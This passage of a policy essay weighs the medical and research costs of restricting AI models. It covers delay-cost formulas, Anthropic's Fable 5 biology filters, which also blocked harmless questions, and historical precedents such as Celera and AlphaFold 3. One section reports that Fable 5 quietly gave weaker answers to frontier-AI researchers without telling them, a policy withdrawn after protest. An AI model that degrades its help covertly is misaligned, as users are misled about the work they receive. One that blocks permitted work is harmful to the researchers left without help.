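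Bostrom told his critics that he does not hold the person-affecting view all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more plausible mixture of views and thinks its implications are worth working out separately. He added that governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to serving all possible future people, since they spend far more on the present population than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste. One critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. The critic thought practically any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if all those now alive lived happily. The critic seems right about ordinary opinion, so the waits in Bostrom's tables are better read as minimums than as recommendations, at least for a technology that really could end the species.

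The impersonal view, however, favors whichever policy lowers existential risk, so it does not automatically support restricting ordinary AI models. By the 2003 reasoning, a one-month delay is worth accepting if it lowers that risk by even one part in 12 billion, but people disagree about which policy lowers it. Some think that published weights increase the danger by spreading powerful tools. Others think they reduce it by letting more people study AI systems and by preventing a small group from controlling them.

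### From superintelligence to one withheld model

In Bostrom's model, a successful launch removes about 97% of deaths, so each day of delay costs about 165,000 lives. Ordinary AI will prevent a much smaller share. Call that share *f*, and suppose that a restriction makes the whole path of AI's medical benefits arrive *d* days late. The number of deaths from the delay is

*d* × *f* × 170,000.

The formula holds however gradually the benefits build up. Suppose AI prevents almost no deaths at first and 1% of them twenty years from now. A 30-day delay means each improvement reaches patients 30 days later, and the total loss equals 30 days of benefit at the final level. With *f* at 1%, that is 30 × 1,700, or 51,000 deaths.

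Nobody knows *f*. If it is 0.1%, the same delay costs 5,100 lives, and if it is 10%, the delay costs 510,000. The formula treats all deaths alike, though a treatment that gives an 85-year-old one more year does less than a vaccine that saves a child. Most of the deaths come years after the 30-day delay, among patients whose treatment arrives a month too late, so researchers still have time to prevent some of them by catching up.

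The 51,000 deaths from a month's delay would be about one in 160,000 of the people now alive. If the delay lowered the chance of a disaster that killed everyone by more than one in 160,000, it would save more lives than were lost by waiting, even without counting future people. For a pandemic that killed 10 million people, the delay would have to lower the probability by about half a percentage point. The person-affecting view therefore supports speed only where the danger is small or where waiting does little to reduce it.

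The figure of 51,000 also assumes that all of AI's medical progress stops for 30 days and then resumes where it left off. A ban on every developer might come close to that. Withholding one model causes far less delay, because its developer can still use it to build the next one and scientists elsewhere can use other models that are nearly as good. Those scientists lose only the withheld model's advantage over the best substitute, for as long as that advantage lasts.

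Suppose, for illustration, that a new model would make medical research 2% faster than the best alternative, and that the restriction shuts out one researcher in ten. In 30 days, the field falls behind by 30 × 2% × 10% = 0.06 days, or about an hour and a half. With *f* at 1%, that would lead to about 100 deaths. If the developer withholds only the weights and anyone can use the model through its servers, the restriction affects only researchers who need their own copy, perhaps because they have to retrain the model or cannot send patient records to an outside company. If they are one researcher in a hundred, about 10 people would die. These losses are permanent, but a delay to the whole field would lead to 51,000 deaths, about 500 times as many as in the first case and 5,000 times as many as in the second.

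Other slow steps in medicine complicate the estimate. Bostrom himself expects that even AI systems just short of superintelligence would not reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. Discovering a drug a month earlier saves nobody if it would only wait longer for space in a trial. But if nothing else holds the drug up, discovering it a month later means patients get it a month later, unless someone makes up the time.

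How often developers delay matters as well as how long. If outsiders always receive new models six months after insiders, they stay six months behind, and the loss doesn't grow with each generation of models. Repeated pauses in development, however, add up. Ten 30-day pauses that each halted the whole field would set it back 300 days.

The breadth of a restriction probably matters most. If one company blocks questions about dangerous viruses, a vaccine researcher can turn to a competitor. If every leading company blocks them, by choice or by government order, there may be no good substitute, and the loss comes much closer to the full formula's estimate. Substitutes also reduce the benefits of a restriction, since attackers can turn to a competitor too. A narrow restriction therefore tends to cause few deaths and prevent little misuse, while a broad one may have large effects on both.

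The forum writer who considered open models that could help amateurs make biological weapons guessed that releasing them would cause perhaps 100,000 deaths a year, or about 8,200 in 30 days. With *f* at 1%, withholding the weights for 30 days would cause more deaths than that only if it delayed all of AI's contribution to medicine by more than about five days. Both numbers are guesses, and a much lower estimate of the danger would change the answer. A developer that withheld one model's weights but kept the hosted version open would be very unlikely to cause a five-day delay, though a rule that stopped every leading model from helping with biology might well cause one.

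## Medical and scientific work held back by restricted access

Claude Fable 5 provides the best record so far of what happens when a developer blocks a model's use in biology. The government suspended the model for 19 days in June 2026 over hacking, but the limits on biology were Anthropic's own choice. They began on launch day, and some were still in force in November.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, published on June 9, Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model. Automated classifiers check each request, and when one is triggered, the older model answers and Anthropic informs the user. Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions involved no hand-off, but that figure includes programmers who never ask about biology. For biologists, the block was nearly total. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic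 puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a quick backlash from AI researchers. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported that harmless questions kept triggering the filter in the following weeks and that some sessions stopped partway through a task.

Anthropic loosened the filter on August 7, 59 days after the launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the change had cut biology hand-offs by about 85% in the company's testing. People could now ask Fable 5 about lab results or symptoms, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

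In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the 85% improvement more narrowly, as a fall in how often the filter stops benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The figure doesn't cover research requests, which Anthropic kept sending to its Opus models. It also counts every request equally, so a pupil's question about cell division weighs as much as a chemist's question about an antidote.

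### Why Anthropic blocked so much

Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company said it no longer trusted that approach because it was worried about well-funded attackers doing risky research, and because its models had become much better at real laboratory problems. In one test, the models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. They did better than specialized protein models, even though Anthropic had not trained them for this task. Someone trying to design a dangerous virus could use the same skill.

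By August, Anthropic was saying that Fable 5 could give such a person "significant uplift", meaning abilities they could not find elsewhere. It also argued that intent is hard to judge from a request. Researchers who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril was developed from research on snake venom.

Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes requests that Anthropic says reached Claude through a platform used by many life scientists, including virologists with civilian and military ties. The people behind the requests tried to disguise the purpose of their work. One scientist wanted help with a grant proposal to genetically modify the chikungunya virus. These cases make the danger less hypothetical, although they come from Anthropic's own account. They also show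 how hard it is to tell dangerous requests from legitimate ones, because vaccine researchers write grant proposals about modified viruses too.

Anthropic defends the broad filter mainly by arguing that holding the whole model back until the safeguards were more precise would have delayed users by "weeks or months". Programmers were clearly better off with the filter. Biologists would have gone without Fable 5's help with biology either way, but with the filter they could at least use the model for other work. The filter therefore harmed biologists only by comparison with an unguarded release, which Anthropic considered too dangerous. Whether Anthropic was right depends on whether attackers could get similar help elsewhere. Outsiders can test this by giving the same tasks to rival models, as Anthropic did with the hacking task in June, but the answer may change whenever a competitor releases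 a new model.

### Access for vetted scientists

At the launch, Anthropic promised to let some biomedical researchers and companies use the model without the biology filter "in the coming weeks", and it was still promising this in August. In September, it announced the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it had developed with the US government, but only US organizations could use the model. By November 9, five months after the launch, Anthropic had expanded the program and biomedical organizations could apply to it, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

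OpenAI's comparable *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have contracts with the company, and OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

Some medical research continued with the strongest models throughout. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) lists six partners, including the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, and mentions Anthropic's own programs for rare muscular dystrophies in children. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reports that the company has set up a biology laboratory. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that an internal model made more than 30 free biology programs run about four times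 as fast. The company is publishing the improved code, which any laboratory can use without access to the model that wrote it.

How much the excluded scientists lose depends on how good the fallback model is. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores for designing binders, small proteins that attach to a target in the body and are often the starting point for a drug. Mythos 5.2, which is limited to vetted users, scored 85.1%, and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.1, the model limited to vetted users in September, scored 79.1%, so by November the cheaper Opus 5.5 could already do this task better. But most scientists use Opus with its safeguards on, and these also block some biology questions. Scientists may lose less from the model's weaker ability than from the questions it won't answer.

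The gap was wider on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, where Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% in September and Opus 5 scored 29.0%. The benchmark covers more than biology, so it is only a rough guide to what a biologist with the weaker model was missing.

Nobody has counted the projects that the restriction delayed or ended. Anthropic can count hand-offs to a weaker model, but not what people did next. They may have accepted the weaker model's answer, gone to a competitor, done the work by hand or given up. A microbiologist in Nigeria described asking three AI systems for help with a Lassa fever vaccine. ChatGPT and Claude held back part of the answer, but DeepSeek helped, so the microbiologist probably lost little time and the safeguards prevented nothing. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that some experts noticed a pause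 in efforts to connect language models to biological tools and thought caution at Anthropic and OpenAI might explain it. They were guessing at the cause, and Fable 5 did not yet exist.

A usable estimate would compare scientists admitted to the program with similar applicants who had to wait. Anthropic could run that comparison, since it decides who gets in and when.

### The steps that wait for a model

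A late discovery harms patients only if it delays their treatment. Most of a new drug's development time comes after the stage at which AI helps most. Joseph DiMasi, Henry Grabowski and Ronald Hansen reported in 2016 that companies took an average of 31 months to get from making a compound to testing it in people. Trials and approval took another 97 months. About 12% of the drugs that entered human trials were eventually approved.

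Anthropic says that Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times faster. If those parts normally take six of the first 31 months, the model would save 5.4 months out of a total of 128, or about 4%.

A temporary restriction does less harm than that. A team that begins the six-month task just as a three-month restriction starts would do half the work by the old methods and the rest with the model. It would finish after 3.3 months instead of 0.6, a delay of 2.7 months. With a fallback model that makes the work five times as fast, it would finish in 1.2 months, a delay of 18 days. If the drug has a 12% chance of approval and would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, and no later step makes up the lost time, the expected number of additional deaths is about 270 without the fallback model and 60 with it. These deaths are easy to overlook because they would happen about a decade later, and a promising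 drug may have dozens of such teams working on it.

Delayed access to AI design tools would set back some treatments more than others. Design took almost none of the time needed to develop the first Covid-19 vaccines. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorized the vaccine in December. Trials took up most of the eleven months in between, and a better design tool could have saved at most two days. A shortage of doses then kept many people waiting into 2021.

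Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most recent AI discoveries have come in subjects such as mathematics, where people can check results quickly. In the life sciences, checking takes more work and money. Mythos 5.1 proposed binders for 12 targets, and nearly half of the designs worked in the laboratory, compared with a typical 10 to 15%. This large improvement probably saves more money than time, because laboratories test many designs side by side.

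AI can shorten later steps as well. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) reports that both institutes use Claude for data analysis and coordination that can stretch projects into years. Digital Watch's *Anthropic unveils Claude Life Sciences to transform research efficiency* describes tools that help with work as late as regulatory reports, and *Anthropic's Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a large saving on paperwork in drug development. A month saved near the end is more likely to bring approval forward by a month than one saved earlier, because fewer queues remain. Checking a trial report also doesn't require knowing how to alter a virus. Developers who draw weapons filters narrowly enough therefore have little reason to block the work that would get drugs to patients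 soonest.

### AI that already helps patients

The best evidence of benefit to patients concerns diagnosis. In Sweden, Kristina Lång of Lund University and colleagues randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. In 2025 they reported that screening with AI support detected 29% more cancers and left radiologists with 44% fewer scans to read. In early 2026 they reported that the AI-supported group also had 12% fewer cancers appear between screenings, though the trial established only that AI support was no worse on that measure. The system was a specialized image reader, so limits on the biology capabilities of general models would not have affected it.

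General models have shown a smaller benefit. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, studied almost 40,000 patient visits in 2025. Clinicians who had an assistant based on GPT-4o made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it, according to doctors who reviewed the records. Patients in the two groups did not clearly differ in how well they said they recovered.

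Drugs designed with AI are further from patients. Insilico Medicine took about 18 months to go from a new biological target to rentosertib, a drug candidate for a fatal scarring of the lungs. It chose the molecule in early 2021 and published the results of a mid-stage trial in 2025. The 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by 98 milliliters on the highest dose and fell by 20 on the placebo, which is promising but far too little evidence for approval. A 2024 review by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed the first phase of human trials, well above the usual rate. About 40% passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works. That is roughly the normal rate, though it is based on only about ten molecules.

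For almost two months, Anthropic's filter on Fable 5 blocked everyday medical questions along with research questions, and users got answers from an Opus model instead. Better advice to a doctor or patient can help the same day, without a decade of trials first. Nobody knows how much worse the Opus answers were. If they were noticeably worse, the block on everyday medical questions may have harmed people sooner than the virology block did. The medical block also had the weakest safety justification, and Anthropic was right to lift it first.

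### What delay has cost in other fields

Economists have tried to measure the harm from slow drug approval since the 1970s, and their estimates depend on what they assume would have happened without the delay. In 1962 the United States began to require proof that a new drug works. The economist Sam Peltzman used the pattern of earlier years to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. He concluded in 1973 that the law had cut the number by more than half, and that patients had lost more from missing drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones. But fewer new drugs appeared in other countries too, so the law can have caused only part of the fall.

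The clinical pharmacologist William Wardell found that in the decade after 1962, far more new medicines were available only in Britain than only in the United States. This comparison depends heavily on the years chosen. Britain had also been quicker to accept thalidomide, which went on sale there in 1958 and caused severe birth defects. An American reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the drug off the US market.

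In 2008, Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated that the benefits of faster US drug reviews outweighed the harms, even under unfavorable assumptions. A 1992 law had let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and reviews became faster. The researchers estimated how long reviews would have taken without the fees, and valued the earlier arrival of the drugs at $14 billion to $31 billion. At $100,000 per year of life, that equals 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. Under worst-case assumptions about drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons, they estimated that at most 56,000 life-years were lost. The gain is a dollar value converted into life-years, not a count of people who survived.

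Golden Rice is the most quoted case. Scientists altered this rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, because a lack of the vitamin blinds and kills children. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million life-years over the previous decade because the rice was not available. In their main calculation, which used the method Wesseler had helped apply to sugar beet, waiting made sense only if the feared costs of the rice were at least $199 million a year.

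The estimate of 1.4 million rests on the doubtful assumption that the rice was available from the early 2000s and that only government approval stood in the way. The first version, in 2000, contained very little beta-carotene, and a version with up to 23 times as much followed only in 2005. In field trials reported in 2014, the rice yielded less than the varieties farmers already grew. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and his colleague Dominic Glover have argued that breeding problems caused much more of the delay than protesters did. The Philippines approved the rice for planting in 2021, and a court stopped it in 2024. The opposition certainly caused some delay, but the estimate attributes the whole decade to it.

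These figures don't carry over to AI models, because drug approval comes at the end of the process, where a month's delay usually means a month without the drug. A biology filter acts mostly at the start, with trials, factories and perhaps a failed experiment still to come, so a month's delay there may not postpone the result by a month. If the Golden Rice estimate was wrong, it was because it treated an early obstacle as the last one. An estimate for AI could easily be wrong in the same way, on a larger scale.

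### How much a late discovery makes up

Defenders of restriction can reply that delays to science are mostly recoverable, because the discoveries are still made. One of Anthropic's own examples supports this. Mythos 5 proposed a new mechanism for a protein in the bacterium *E. coli*, and a laboratory working independently on the same problem produced evidence for it. Without the model, biologists would have learned much the same thing at about the same time.

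If another team later makes a delayed discovery, the knowledge is not lost, and in a crowded field most of the benefit is kept too. But the delay still harms patients who needed the treatment in the meantime, including survivors with damage that a later drug can't reverse, such as a child with muscular dystrophy whose muscle has already wasted away. The delay tends to be longest for rare diseases, because few teams study them and a competitor is less likely to make the same discovery. If a small team drops its project altogether, patients wait until somebody else takes it up, and the team is harmed as well.

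Some discoveries also need to arrive by a certain time to be useful. Moderna could design its Covid vaccine in two days because researchers working on an earlier coronavirus had learned how to hold the virus's spike protein in the right shape, and had published the method in 2017. If they had taken three years longer, the pandemic would already have begun. Nobody in 2017 could have known which patients would need the method. Such deadlines are most likely in virology, one of the subjects that Anthropic still kept from the public version in August, but virology is also where allowing too much access could kill the most people.

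## Lasting effects of temporary restrictions on open research

Someone who gets a useful model late can start work with it the next morning, but a research field may take longer to restart because scientists depend on colleagues who know the methods, on shared tools and on each other's willingness to publish. If a restriction damages these, the harm continues after access returns. As the developer's example showed, even a small lasting loss can make a short wait a mistake.

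Nobody has measured the lasting effects of temporary restrictions on AI research. The best evidence comes from four restrictions in the life sciences, which researchers studied by comparing each restricted subject with a similar unrestricted one. Two ended early enough for the studies to cover what happened afterward. The other two were still in force when they were studied, so they show only how scientists behave during a restriction.

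### A year of research that nobody made up

The Human Genome Project, a public effort to read the whole of human DNA, put new data online within 24 hours. Its private rival Celera published an incomplete draft in 2001 and stopped sequencing. For up to two years, Celera kept contractual control over the genes it had read and the public project had not. Academics could use the data free for noncommercial work, but companies paid for access and had to negotiate a license for anything they wanted to sell. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year rather than wait, even though they knew the public project would reach the same genes by 2003.

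Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, followed 1,682 genes that Celera had controlled. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each of these genes to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for genes that the public project sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others. Celera's terms did not cause all of this gap, because the public project had started with genes of known medical value and left Celera with less promising ones.

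Williams therefore also compared Celera's genes with one another. The public project freed 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier research on a gene did not predict the year it was freed. Once both groups were free, scientists published papers on them at about the same yearly rate. But through the end of the data, a smaller share of the genes freed in 2003 had at least a tentative link to a trait. Williams could not rule out that a year of research was permanently lost because of the extra year under Celera's terms. The evidence for this is moderate, since the gap between the groups was statistically significant in only some years. Across all the methods, Celera's terms reduced later research and products by 20 to 30%.

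The field resumed normal work but did not speed up to make up for lost time. As far as Williams could tell, the gap did not widen either. The formula for deaths during a delay assumes the same steady gap, but the strong form of the objection from delay requires a shift that keeps reducing what a field produces after the restriction ends.

Even such mild terms affected academics, who could use the data for free. One scientist told Williams she wasn't sure whether the ban on redistribution stopped her from sharing the data with her own graduate students. Many biologists at the time also hoped to sell what they discovered, and a company that asked Celera for a license had to reveal its idea to a possible competitor.

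The loss may be smaller than it looks. Scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have studied other genes instead, in which case the loss is only the difference in value between the project they preferred and the one they did. Competition from Celera may also have sped up the public project, which moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after Celera entered the race. Williams did not estimate whether people were better off overall.

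### Recovery, and who took part in it

DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering laboratory mice. The Cre-lox technique lets researchers switch off a gene in chosen tissues, and the Onco technique produces mice prone to cancer. Through most of the 1990s, academics who wanted such mice needed a license. DuPont also claimed rights over their later discoveries and required annual progress reports, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). The US National Institutes of Health persuaded DuPont to relax its terms for Cre-lox mice in 1998 and for Onco mice in 1999, after which academics needed only a one-page form and a small fee.

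Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, compared 130 of these mice with about 2,000 that the agreements did not affect. Scientists who use a mouse customarily cite its founding paper, so citations roughly measure its use. After a two-year adjustment period, citations to the newly opened mice were 30% higher than the comparison predicted. The increase was 22% in the first three years and 43% after that.

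This looks like a real but slow recovery, mostly among researchers who had not used the mice before. Citations by senior scientists new to a given mouse rose by 38%, while the estimated 13% rise among earlier users was too uncertain to be evidence of an increase. The newcomers also used the mice to study new subjects, and the number of research keywords never before linked to a mouse rose by 26%. The restriction had mainly kept out people who had worked on other things instead. A study of citations can't show how far their work would have progressed if DuPont had never imposed its terms.

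In the published version, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) add that the freer terms did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. In this case, that answers an argument for restriction, that inventors would stop inventing if they lost control of the results.

In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, but only on cell lines that already existed. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) counts the papers, in the United States and elsewhere, that built on 16 founding studies of these cells. It compares them with papers on RNA interference, a gene-silencing method that also dates from 1998 but faced no such limits. American stem-cell output fell 35 to 40% short of what the comparison predicted. The shortfall was largest in 2003, when output was about 40% of the expected level relative to other countries.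 By 2007 the shortfall was too small to detect.

The limits stayed in force until 2009, so American scientists recovered by finding other money rather than by regaining access. Harvard opened a stem-cell institute in 2004, had about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept the work physically separate from anything the government paid for. The 25 leading research universities recovered almost completely, while other American institutions made up only part of the loss.

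These results are encouraging for defenders of restriction, with two reservations. The decline began in 2001, before the policy could have affected many publications, so some of it probably came from uncertainty about what the new administration would do. There is similar uncertainty about AI policy. Harvard's solution of using donor money would also be much harder to repeat in AI, because very few donors could pay to train a frontier model.

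### Work that moved abroad and work that became isolated

Foreign partners also helped American stem-cell researchers. Papers Americans wrote with colleagues abroad dipped in 2001 and then held up, while papers by Americans alone fell much further. Furman and colleagues suspect that scientists with little money of their own teamed up with laboratories in countries with looser rules. When work moves abroad, somebody still does it, so patients lose less than the restricting country does. The move is a bigger problem for a government that restricts research to keep a lead over other countries.

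The rules on dangerous pathogens had nearly the opposite effect. US laws passed in 2001 and 2002, after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, required background checks, guards and detailed records for laboratories that handled anthrax, Ebola and similar agents. In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (2010), Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and colleagues found that the field had more papers and more new authors after 2002 than before, but it also had much more money, and each paper cost two to five times as much.

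*Pathogen Security* gives the figures behind that estimate. Papers per million dollars fell from 17 to 3 for anthrax and from 14 to 6 for Ebola. They also fell from 26 to 17 for a microbe that the rules did not cover, so part of the decline had other causes. If anthrax and Ebola research had declined only in that proportion, they would have produced about 11 and 9 papers per million dollars, respectively. The rules cannot be blamed for all of the remaining gap, because funding for dangerous pathogens rose very quickly and laboratories new to a subject spend money for years before they publish much.

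In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, some scientists told Grant that projects took twice as long. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at a US Army institute, needed about a month in 1998 to get clearance for the highest-security laboratory. A decade later, newcomers waited six to nine months before they could begin training. Hensley's group also spent nine months trying to get a sample from Germany of the virus that had killed an American soldier. By then, other countries had adopted similar laws, and their laboratories had become reluctant to send samples. Casman said that American anthrax researchers were working less with foreign ones.

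The pathogen laws did not end, so they provide no evidence about whether a field recovers after restrictions are lifted. They are the closest of the four to trusted access for AI, because approved scientists kept their access but had to spend time and money to do so. A lasting vetting scheme can keep increasing the time and money each result takes without a noticeable drop in the number of papers.

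### AlphaFold 3

In May 2024, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3, an AI model that predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. *Nature* published the paper without the code, which the journal normally expects authors to make available. Scientists could use the model through a website, but it at first allowed ten predictions a day and did not let them test most drug candidates. More than 1,000 people signed a letter of protest. DeepMind promised to release the code for academic use within six months and did so that November, giving the weights to academics who applied for them.

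By then other groups had started to rebuild the model. The Chinese company Baidu and the American startup Chai Discovery had released versions by September 2024. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published Boltz-1 within days of DeepMind's release, with weights that companies could also use. In 2025 the MIT team released Boltz-2, which also estimates how tightly a molecule binds to its target, and the OpenFold consortium released a preview of its own reconstruction.

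The field recovered, and it may even have ended up with more open tools than if DeepMind had published everything at once. Several skilled teams spent months duplicating existing work, which is an ordinary forgone benefit, though they also learned how to build such models. They could do this because the *Nature* paper described the method in detail, including the main steps of the program. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced a stronger system for drug design and reported its results without explaining how it worked, so outsiders will find it much harder to rebuild. AlphaFold 3 is therefore a reassuring precedent for withholding code and weights, but not for withholding the method too.

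### Hidden limits on AI research in Fable 5

Anthropic's restrictions on Fable 5 covered AI research as well as hacking and biology. In a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, its safety report, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 would give weaker help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that users were told when a biology or hacking filter stepped in, but AI developers would get a deliberately poorer answer without being told. Anthropic expected this to affect about three requests in 10,000.

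Researchers protested within hours of the launch on June 9, 2026. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would widen its lead by using its best model for its own frontier research while weakening it for everyone else. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Some of the critics usually side with Anthropic on safety.

The next day Anthropic apologized and said it would make the limits visible. In an explanation reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said it had hidden the filter to launch sooner. Users can probe a visible filter, it explained, so a visible one has to be sturdier and takes longer to build, while a hidden one could be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. Under the new policy, flagged requests went openly to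 Opus 4.8, as blocked biology questions already did. The protest ended the secrecy but not the limit on AI development, which Willison also wanted Anthropic to drop.

For research, the secrecy was the worse part. A scientist who is refused help knows to look elsewhere, but one who unknowingly gets poor help may abandon a good idea, believing it doesn't work. That mistake can outlast the restriction because nobody knows which experiments to repeat. The hidden restriction lasted days at most, so it can't have spoiled much work. It is harder to tell whether it made researchers less willing to rely on hosted models. The angry posts from that week show what some people thought, but nobody has counted how many changed their tools afterwards.

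### Developers between open and closed release

*How to Think About Open Weight Models*, from the software analyst firm RedMonk, counted 96 models in September 2026 and found 51% of them open in some way. A single count can't show a trend. The histories of individual companies are more informative, and they show that some have become more open and others less.

| Developer | Earlier practice | Later practice |
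|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Published GPT-2's weights in 2019, then kept GPT-3 closed | Published the weights of gpt-oss in 2025 |
| Meta | Published the weights of its Llama models | Never released the largest Llama; kept Muse Spark closed and promised weights for a smaller version |
| Moonshot | Published Kimi K2 under a fairly loose license | Published Kimi K3 under a stricter one |
| Alibaba | Kept Qwen 3.8-Max closed | Opened a small version without commercial limits and the largest one with them |

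Companies are also taking longer to publish a model's weights after announcing it. Meta's delay grew from zero days for Llama 2 to 96 days for Llama 3.1, and it never published the weights of Behemoth, its largest Llama model. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers usually take 10 to 14 days, while American developers often take 100 or more, if they publish the weights at all. Early delays were mostly for safety reviews, but RedMonk thinks the reasons are now more often commercial.

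In August 2025, the AI Frontiers commentary described developers as settling on open release for models behind the frontier and closed release for models at it, a pattern that later events mostly fit. OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than the company's closed models, and released the stronger GPT-5 two days later. DeepSeek's three-tier policy of December 2026 would put much the same rule in writing. Open release limited to models behind the frontier is still very useful to small businesses, but less useful to people who study what the newest models can do.

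### How a habit of openness could wear away

The mouse study suggests how a field might lose people. Scientists deterred by DuPont's terms started other projects instead of waiting for the terms to change. A doctoral student choosing a subject for the next five years may do the same. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, writing as a Cornell professor while also employed by Google DeepMind, calls open models a lifeline for academic research, including his own. If the models a student needs stay closed for a year or two, the student may pick another subject or join a company that has them. Lifting the restriction later would not bring that person back, and the field would have one fewer person to teach the next group of students.

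Shared tools can also fall out of use. By August 2025, outside developers had shared more than 140,000 altered versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to AI Frontiers. When a company stops publishing, these versions stay available but depend on a model that nobody updates. Some tools remain useful after the model they were made for falls out of use. Programmers wrote llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary computers, for Meta's first Llama, and now use it for models from many companies. It kept its users when Meta pulled back because others went on publishing.

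Publication is probably the most fragile of these habits, because each developer's willingness to publish depends on whether the others do. A company that keeps publishing while its rivals stop helps them and gets no help in return. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training method, citing both competition and safety. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away," Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, said of model weights.

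Officials can't reverse a change of this kind by lifting a restriction, because nobody ordered it. That makes it the best candidate for an irreversible cost of restriction, but it also makes it harder to blame restriction for the loss. If companies stop publishing because publishing loses them money, they would have stopped without any safety policy, and a rule that delayed release by three months did not cause the loss. Critics need cases in which a safety restriction changed a company's decision, or in which a company used safety as cover for a decision it wanted to make anyway. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science policy, said the hidden limits in Fable 5 had greatly strengthened the suspicion that AI companies use safety as cover in this way. The public record doesn't show how often they do.

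### Whether openness comes back

Closed periods do not have to be permanent, as defenders of restriction can point out. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights nine months after refusing to, DeepMind gave academics AlphaFold 3, and Alibaba opened part of a model that it had kept closed. OpenAI also returned to open language models after GPT-3 and its successors, though this took almost six years. Open release survived in the meantime because other companies and universities kept practicing it, not because OpenAI's staff remembered how. Unlike a restriction on one developer, a six-year rule covering every developer would restrict those organizations too.

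The older cases also involved things with no close substitute. A scientist studying one of Celera's genes could not get the same answer from a different gene. A laboratory that tried to do without DuPont's mice stood to lose at least 18 months and could still have infringed the patents. But someone shut out of an AI model usually has an alternative that is nearly as good. In September 2026 RedMonk judged the open-weight Kimi K3 comparable to Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model until June. Researchers who need to retrain a capable model or examine its internals can use Kimi K3 if they have enough hardware, or a smaller model if they have less. So for most AI research, the losses from withholding one model should be well below the 20 to 30% that Williams found.

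One weakness of this reply is that it depends on somebody continuing to publish the substitute, and Artzi asks who will pay for that. Volunteers can write open-source software in their spare time, but training a model requires buying hardware and electricity. The companies that now give weights away may depend on investors or the Chinese state. Moonshot's stricter license and DeepSeek's tiers suggest that the supply could shrink.

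Substitutes also don't help scientists who study the restricted model itself. They can learn little from Kimi K3 about why Fable 5 refuses one request and grants another, or whether its safety training can be undone. These researchers are in a similar position to the biologists who wanted Celera's genes, and a year without access may well leave them a year behind. There are few of them, and a developer could let them examine the weights on its own premises without publishing anything.

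## Competitive positions that change during a delay

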